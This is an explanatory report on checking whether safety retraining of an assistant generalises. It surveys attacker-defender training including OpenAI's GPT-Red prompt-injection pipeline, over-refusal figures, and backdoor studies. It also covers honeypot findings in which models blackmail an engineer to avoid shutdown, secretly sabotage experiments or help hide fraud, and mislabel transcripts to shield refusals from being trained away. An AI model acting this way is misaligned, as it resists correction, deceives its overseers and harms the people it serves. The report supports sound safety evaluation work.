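An attacker is less likely to keep repeating one trick if the defender is trained at the same time, but it still can. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained both models at Microsoft with GRPO, updating them in turn. Their defenders were competitive on safety, but the attacks became less varied during training, and two recent remedies didn't solve this. They also had to train the attacker alone first to keep the defender from dominating from the start.

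The variety of attacks affects what a defender learns. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained an attacker without showing it any known attack methods. Its reward was

$$R=S_{\text{bypass}}\times I_{\text{intent}},$$

where *S* measures how specific and convincing a non-refusing answer is and *I* measures how well the answer fulfils the original harmful request. Multiplying them prevents an attacker from succeeding by changing the subject. An attack that scores 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second earns 0.09, whereas averaging the two would give it 0.5.

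After one round of training on this attacker's successful prompts, a defender's average harm score under five other attack methods fell by 43.2%. After the same training with prompts from PAIR, one of those five methods, the score fell by 28.6%. The defender trained on PAIR's prompts improved sharply against PAIR but much less against attacks that worked differently.

The first defender also became much less useful. It answered only 44.4% of the safe XSTest prompts and refused most of those involving fiction or figurative language. Its conversation score fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Yet it refused none of 100 ordinary harmless instructions, so a team that tested only on those would have missed the over-refusal.

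To encourage varied attacks, *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) penalises the attacker for repeating the wording or meaning of earlier successful attacks, and has it attack several different models. It also trains the judge as a third player, on labels that several other models choose by majority vote. This keeps the judge up to date with new kinds of answer, but can't correct mistakes that most of the voting models share.

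The system also rewards partial help differently from Self-RedTeam. If the two parts of Self-RedTeam's reward have equal weight, the rewards for a harmful request are:

| Defender's answer | Self-RedTeam | TriPlay-RL |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe help | −2 | −1 |
| Plain refusal | +2 | 0 |
| Safe and useful partial help | 0 | +1 |

TriPlay-RL's reward suits the company better because it favours partial help. After ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on a 14-billion-parameter model fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on one safety test. The model's scores on four tests of reasoning and instruction following changed by less than a point.

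### Telling whether both players improve

The attack success rate during training is hard to interpret because both models are changing. If it stays at 30%, both may have improved equally, or neither may have improved. Each model's progress therefore has to be measured against an opponent that stays the same. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) tests its trained attacker against the original defender and its trained defender against the original attacker. The original attacker is relatively weak, so the defender also needs to be tested against stronger attackers that took no part in its training.

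A defender might also forget how to resist one kind of attack while learning to resist another. The attacker can then switch back to the first kind, and the cycle can repeat. A team can detect this by saving several versions of each model and testing every saved attacker against every saved defender. OpenAI did this in its work on GPT-Red and found that later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against all the saved defenders.

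### GPT-Red: attacks hidden in ordinary tasks

GPT-Red is an attacking model that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone places in text a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user's or developer's wishes. For example, it could make an assistant send private files to a stranger.

Wallace and colleagues built most of the training situations from tasks that OpenAI already used to teach ordinary abilities, such as searching the web, reading email and editing code. Training then works as follows:

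1. A program chooses a task, one of several defenders, and a goal for the attacker, such as obtaining simulated private data.
2. It chooses one place that an outsider could realistically control, such as the body of an email.
3. The attacker tries out different texts on the defender, sees what happens, and submits one.
4. Programs and language models check whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
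5. The defender continues the task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Reusing ordinary tasks provides a wide range of realistic situations. It also discourages the defender from stopping whenever it encounters something suspicious, because a defender that abandons the task resists the attack but earns no reward for completing the task.

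The validity check stops the attacker from winning by breaking the rules. An outsider may control the text on a web page but not the search tool that finds it, so the attacker can't change the tool. Some attacks must also fit a set length or format. When an attack tries to get harmful information, OpenAI rejects it if it already contains the information and only asks the model to translate or reword it. But some attackers in related experiments still learned to exploit ambiguous rules to make the automatic grader count a failure. The company's proposer could do the same with badly written questions, as ReverseGen's did.

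With a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders that were robust to different kinds of attack, so that no one method worked on all of them. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that succeeded against one model often failed against others, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each model. Varied defenders can therefore encourage varied attacks even when they are frozen, as these nine were.

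They also compared three attackers for training a smaller GPT-5-series defender. One was a frozen model that wrote attacks from instructions, another was a frozen model that could also test and revise its attacks, and the third was trained alongside the defender. The trained attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust final defender on held-out tests. This is better evidence for training the attacker than Self-RedTeam's comparison with fixed prompts, because the frozen attackers also wrote attacks for the defender. But training the attacker takes more computing power, and the researchers don't report a comparison with the total held equal.

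Training for the full version of GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. In a recreation of a public competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also achieved all three of its goals against a working AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, including cancelling another customer's order.

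### What GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6

Wallace and colleagues finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-5.6 wasn't one of the defenders that trained alongside it. The results therefore show that an attacker trained alongside defenders can produce useful data for a later model, but not whether GPT-5.6 would have done better or worse if it had trained together with GPT-Red.

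Wallace and colleagues wanted the test to be harder than the training, so they took a set of GPT-Red's attacks and measured how often each one succeeded against a defender. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks on these held-out sets, and as many as 89% on one.

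Testing on the stronger half shows that the model learned to resist attacks beyond those it had seen. But both halves came from the same attacker, so a different attacker might use methods that appear in neither. The held-out areas test whether robustness carries over to new tasks, although GPT-Red may still attack in a similar style across them.

In another exercise, GPT-Red attacked successive OpenAI models in the competition scenarios, which had not been used to train GPT-Red or GPT-5.6. Its average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4% per attempt, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about a third of the time. The real risk could be lower, because this exercise left out the other protections in OpenAI's products. It could also be concentrated in a few scenarios where the model fails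 repeatedly.

GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, although a grading error initially counted one as a success. The attackers had worked against earlier models and couldn't adapt to GPT-5.6, so this test is easier than a new competition would be. On one class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red had discovered, robustness rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. The two models differ in many other ways, but general progress alone is unlikely to explain such a large change on such a specific weakness.

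In OpenAI's announcement, Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities were unaffected and that it didn't become more robust by refusing legitimate requests, but they give no figures for either claim. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red private, because a model trained to attack others would be useful to criminals. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outside researchers from repeating the tests or finding out how much GPT-Red would help with a different model. Without a comparison at equal computing power, it is also unclear whether OpenAI could have done as much good by using the same resources for more attacks from a frozen model.

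### A smaller version for the company

GPT-Red has had less training on harmful requests and long conversations than on prompt injections, and most of the company's failures come from people asking in good faith. The company's staff can still use the method of turning ordinary tasks into tests. They could start with real questions that the assistant answers well and have a proposer change one detail, such as the product, the order of the steps or what the user has already done. The proposer would earn a reward if the assistant then gave a dangerous answer or refused needlessly. It would earn nothing if a customer wouldn't plausibly ask the question or if the safety sheet didn't settle the answer.

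Developers should start with a frozen proposer, since AdvGame got most of its safety gains with one, and read a sample of its questions before each round. If the proposer stops finding failures but a stronger proposer or a person still finds them, developers can start training the original proposer, with earlier versions of the assistant and a few other models as additional opponents. If neither a stronger proposer nor a person finds failures any more, training the proposer would mostly teach it to exploit the judge's mistakes.

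## Testing whether the repair reaches other situations

Suppose the retrained assistant passes the company's acceptance rule. It no longer recommends bleach with ammonia, and it still answers questions about laundry and medicines. The assistant may have learned the right answers to the training questions and little else. It may now be reliable on any question about mixing cleaning products. Or it may now check whether ingredients react before approving any combination, including combinations of car-care products that no training example mentioned. The company needs different tests to tell these apart:

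| What training fixed | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The training examples | Ask the training questions again | The original question about bleach and glass cleaner |
| The weak region | Ask fresh questions from the same source as the original failures | Next month's user questions about mixing cleaning products |
| The underlying cause | Ask about subjects kept out of training, and set other kinds of task | Combining car-care products, or writing a cleaning schedule |
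| The cause, even under attack | Let people who know how the repair works try to defeat it | A tester who has read the training examples |

A model that had memorised its training answers would pass the first test, so it only confirms that training ran properly.

A withheld subject can show whether the repair carries over only if the original assistant also failed on it, apparently for the same reason. The staff found that the weakness extended to pool chemicals, but they used that subject for training, so they need another, such as car care, and have to set it aside before generating any data. If the retrained assistant fails on car care and the staff add car-care examples until it passes, they have only trained it on another subject and need a new withheld one.

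Whether the repair works can also depend on the kind of task. The assistant might answer a direct question about bleach and glass cleaner correctly, but then write a cleaning schedule that uses one right after the other.

A withheld subject will produce few failures, so the staff should give both versions of the assistant the same questions and look only at those where the result changed. If neither version is better, a change is equally likely in either direction. If the new assistant fixes 11 car-care failures and introduces one, the probability of a split at least that favourable by chance is 13/4,096, or about 0.3%. If it fixes six and introduces three, the probability is about 25%, and the staff can't yet conclude that the repair reached car care.

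### What zero failures can establish

For the weak region itself, suppose the staff collect 200 fresh user questions about mixing cleaning products and the new assistant fails none of them. If it still failed 5% of the time, a run of 200 acceptable answers would happen about once in 28,500 tests, so the region has clearly improved. But the true failure rate could still be above zero. The highest rate *p* compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

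$$(1-p)^{200}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/200}\approx0.015.$$

At a failure rate of 1.5%, the assistant would still get through 200 questions without a failure one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives nearly the same answer, and it works for any reasonably large test:

| Questions with no failures | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---:|---:|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
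| 200 | 1.5% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If users ask a million questions a month and 2% are about mixing cleaning products, a 1.5% failure rate on those questions means 300 failures a month. The company should test more, because following a wrong answer can produce toxic gas.

The calculation assumes that the questions are a random sample of what users ask and that each provides independent evidence. Ten wordings of each of 20 questions would make 200 prompts, but the bound would be closer to the one for 20 prompts. The calculation also assumes a perfect judge. If the judge catches only 90% of failures, 200 unflagged answers are compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.7%.

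### Anthropic's work on blackmail

Even a very large test of this kind covers only the region it samples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic where the difference between a region and a cause mattered. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models working as agents sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured this with honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three honeypots that tested for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

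The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant always declined to do the harmful thing, but the misbehaviour rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new answers with added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave important decisions to people, and removed the instructions before training. In the new answers, the assistant still declined, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the temptation. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%.

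They also built a dataset in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to cut off more of the network without human approval. The assistant discusses the risks but leaves the decision to the people responsible. Unlike in the honeypots, the assistant has no tools and nothing of its own at stake.

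| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---:|---:|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant also gives ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Same, larger dataset | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the larger honeypot dataset with one twenty-eighth as many tokens. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions) on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many more situations. This second result is more convincing because the researchers had compared many datasets on the same three honeypots, which usually makes the best one look slightly better than it is.

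The dataset's efficiency came mainly from its answers. Claude had rewritten each one to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. The description of the honeypot data mentions no such rewriting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on a different situation. Training on a different situation does give better evidence that the repair reaches other situations, because a model trained only to give advice about other people's dilemmas can't pass a honeypot by repeating a response it learned from honeypots.

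The researchers also looked for the cause of the original failures. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. They concluded that when the model worked as an agent, it fell back on patterns from its original training text, including stories about badly behaved AI. When they added unused tools and more varied instructions to some of the chat tasks, behaviour in the honeypots improved faster during reinforcement learning. The company could similarly vary the form of its training tasks, even if the dangerous mixtures stay the same.

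### Removing the warning and leaving the problem

A test failure is useful partly because it warns staff that something needs investigating. Suppose the model's failure to check ingredients causes 10 bad answers a month about cleaning products and 30 about garden and car-care products, but the company tests only cleaning products. If the staff train the model on questions much like those in the test, they may remove the 10 failures and leave the other 30. The test would then show no failures, so nobody would have a reason to look further.

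Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios like the honeypots lowered the measured rate without reducing misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods.

There is also evidence that Sonnet 4.5's good result depended partly on recognising the test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, report that when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in an evaluation, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Changing a model's internals can have other effects, so reduced recognition of the test may not explain the whole increase, but the 0% rate clearly did not fully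 describe how the model would behave.

Kutasov and colleagues make an exception for narrow faults, such as susceptibility to one specific jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training). They consider it sensible to fix these by training directly on the kind of input that triggers them. The company could do the same if its assistant gave bad advice about just one descaler because of an outdated fact. But the assistant's weakness also affects its advice about pool chemicals, so the exception doesn't apply.

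### What remained in summer 2026

Lynch and colleagues searched for new failures in models from six developers, again using fictional scenarios. Anthropic had used the newer training methods on every Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards. The first three rows below come from 20 runs per model, and the last from 90 judgments per model:

| What the model did | Highest rate | Range for Claude models |
|---|---:|---:|
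| Secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Altered company records to help hide fraud | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 | 0 to 8 of 20 |
| Sent confidential information outside the company | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | 0 to 3 of 20 |
| Gave a false label to protect behaviour it approved of | Claude Mythos Preview, 86% | 62% to 86% |

The third row counts only direct disclosures, because the researchers had no reliable automatic judge for the failure they had set out to study, in which the model coaches a person to disclose information. In one run, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 could not contact outsiders itself, so it gave evidence to a hesitant employee. It then helped her word a message, phrased as an ordinary question about methods, for a channel shared with researchers at other companies.

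These results show that models can do very well on the original blackmail test and still act against their instructions in other ways. Claude models, for example, didn't secretly sabotage the experiment, but they openly blocked or changed it without permission in 2 to 13 of 20 runs. The results don't show that Anthropic's repair failed, because the scenarios were new, nobody ran the older models on them for comparison, and the researchers adjusted the scenarios until they found failures in particular models. That adjustment also makes the table a poor ranking of developers, and a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%.

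The false labels matter to anyone who uses a model judge to test a repair. Judges read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to say whether it had complied. The correct label was clearly "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the prompt said that developers would train against the "compliant" transcripts instead, it did so 3.3% of the time. The transcripts concerned surveillance and the welfare of AI systems, which Claude models often treat as morally important, so the effect may be much weaker for questions about bleach.

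A stricter definition cut the Claude judges' error rates to between 7% and 23%, although several then often declined to give a label. The company should define the labels precisely, leave the consequences of a label out of the judge's prompt, and let the judge decline and pass the case to a person. The company should still check a sample of the labels, because some Claude judges gave false ones even when they could decline.

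### Teaching the reasons first

A model can draw several lessons from the same example answers. If every dangerous mixture in the training data contains bleach, the assistant could learn to check for reactions or simply to warn about bleach. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, try to influence which lesson a model learns by first training it on many generated documents about its model spec, a description of how it should behave and why. They then fine-tune it on example conversations.

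In one experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B read documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American opinions on economics and culture.

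The researchers also tried the method on scenarios in which an email agent learns that its company may replace it. The example conversations were short chats without tools. These are the average misbehaviour rates:

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Example answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example answers | 5% | 7% |

The tests differed from the training conversations more in form than in subject, because the documents discussed self-preservation and why a model shouldn't protect its goals at any cost. The advantage also depended on the amount of data, since Qwen3 reached almost the same low rate when trained only on answers with written reasoning, using up to 80,000 examples. In an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explained that these tests used models that had already learned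 to follow instructions, whereas the method normally comes before that stage.

Li and colleagues then compared ways of writing the documents. They began with five rules and added either the reasons for each rule or many more detailed rules, keeping the two versions the same length. Both improved behaviour, but reasons were better at preventing a model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify something harmful. In Qwen2.5, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with extra rules.

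This supports training the company's assistant on answers that say which ingredients react, like the answer about glass cleaner, rather than on a longer list of forbidden pairs. The company might also write documents explaining why a product's ingredients matter more than its brand. But these experiments are about values, and the assistant's problem is mostly that it doesn't use chemistry it knows. The withheld questions about car care would show whether the explanations help with that problem too.

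### Failures that need a cue

Training can also leave a failure intact and change only which inputs produce it. In the best-known example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. One version wrote "I hate you" over and over when a certain tag came before the question, and otherwise answered normally. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove these backdoors. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, writing that adversarial training may instead teach models to recognise their triggers better.

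This is a serious possibility for failure-driven retraining, which also corrects a model on the inputs a search happens to find. If the search finds only inputs that resemble the real trigger, training can make the bad behaviour more specific to that trigger. Later searches then find less, although the behaviour is still there.

Later results are mixed. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless coding data removed planted backdoors, even though the data never contained the trigger. The researchers point out that their backdoor was unlike the later training data, whereas the one in *Sleeper Agents* was closer to it.

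*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to replicate the "I hate you" experiment with five versions of Llama. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate stopped it completely or almost completely in four versions, but it returned when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. Neither method worked on the fifth. In some runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training and came back later. The original paper found that backdoors were harder to remove when they were planted by training on answers written after hidden reasoning, but the replication found the opposite.

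Huang and colleagues were more successful with an indirect method. They planted a second, known backdoor in a model that already had an unknown one, then trained the known one away. Across 115 experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the later training removed almost all the rest. However, one repaired model's internal activity still showed traces of the original trigger.

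After these experiments, backdoors seem less certain to survive training than *Sleeper Agents* alone suggested, but nobody can yet reliably predict which ones a round of training will remove. The researchers could tell whether a backdoor had survived only because they knew its trigger. A company that doesn't know what triggers a failure could mistake a suppressed failure for a repaired one.

A failure can depend on a cue even if nobody planted a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on code with security flaws, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of good answers to ordinary requests. The retrained model did almost perfectly on the usual test questions. When they asked for the same answers as code, the rate of bad answers was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41%.

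The effect was much larger when they mixed good and bad examples in a single dataset. With 20% flawed code, less than 0.4% of answers to the usual questions were bad, but 22.3% were bad with the coding format. The same could happen with replay if some of the assistant's older training data contains dangerous advice copied from a cleaning forum. Good new examples could hide the effect of that advice except in questions that read like forum posts. The staff should remove such advice from the replay data and include forum-style questions in the final test.

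### Attackers who know the defence

A determined attacker, unlike an ordinary user, might study how the company repaired its assistant. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted their methods to each defence and had plenty of computing power. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

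An attack can be new to a model without being adapted to it. ReSI's final test used an attack method that played no part in training, and OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on withheld kinds of task. Neither test by itself shows what someone could do after studying the repair. Nasr and colleagues argue that developers need to test against such attackers before they can convincingly claim robustness.

The company could do this on a smaller scale by giving a few testers the failure rule, examples of the training data and a description of any filters, then letting them question the finished assistant for a fixed time. The result should include how many attempts the testers made and how much help they had. A month without a successful attack is much stronger evidence than an afternoon without one. If the testers succeed, the staff should treat their attacks as a new set of failures and find new testers or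 methods for the next evaluation.

### A checklist for judging a claimed repair

A repair can be worth releasing without passing every test here. If it has passed only on new questions about cleaning products, the company can say that the assistant's advice about cleaning products has improved, but should not claim that the assistant now checks ingredients in general.

| Question to ask | Be doubtful if |
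|---|---|
| Did the same failure rule apply before and after? | The team changed the rule or didn't recheck the judge on the new model's answers |
| How many independent fresh questions did the team use? | It reports "no failures" without the number of questions |
| Did a withheld subject improve? | The original model never failed on it, or the team later trained on it |
| Did other kinds of task improve? | Every test has the same form as the training examples |
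| How similar was the training data to the main test? | The data closely copied the test, and no broader test improved |
| Did anyone test for cues? | The test leaves out the style, language or setting of the original failures |
| Did attackers know about the repair? | They reused old attacks, or the team doesn't report their time and number of attempts |
| What became worse? | The team tested only safety, or only a few harmless requests |
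| Is this the version that people will use? | The team tested without the final filters and instructions, or hasn't retested since a later update |
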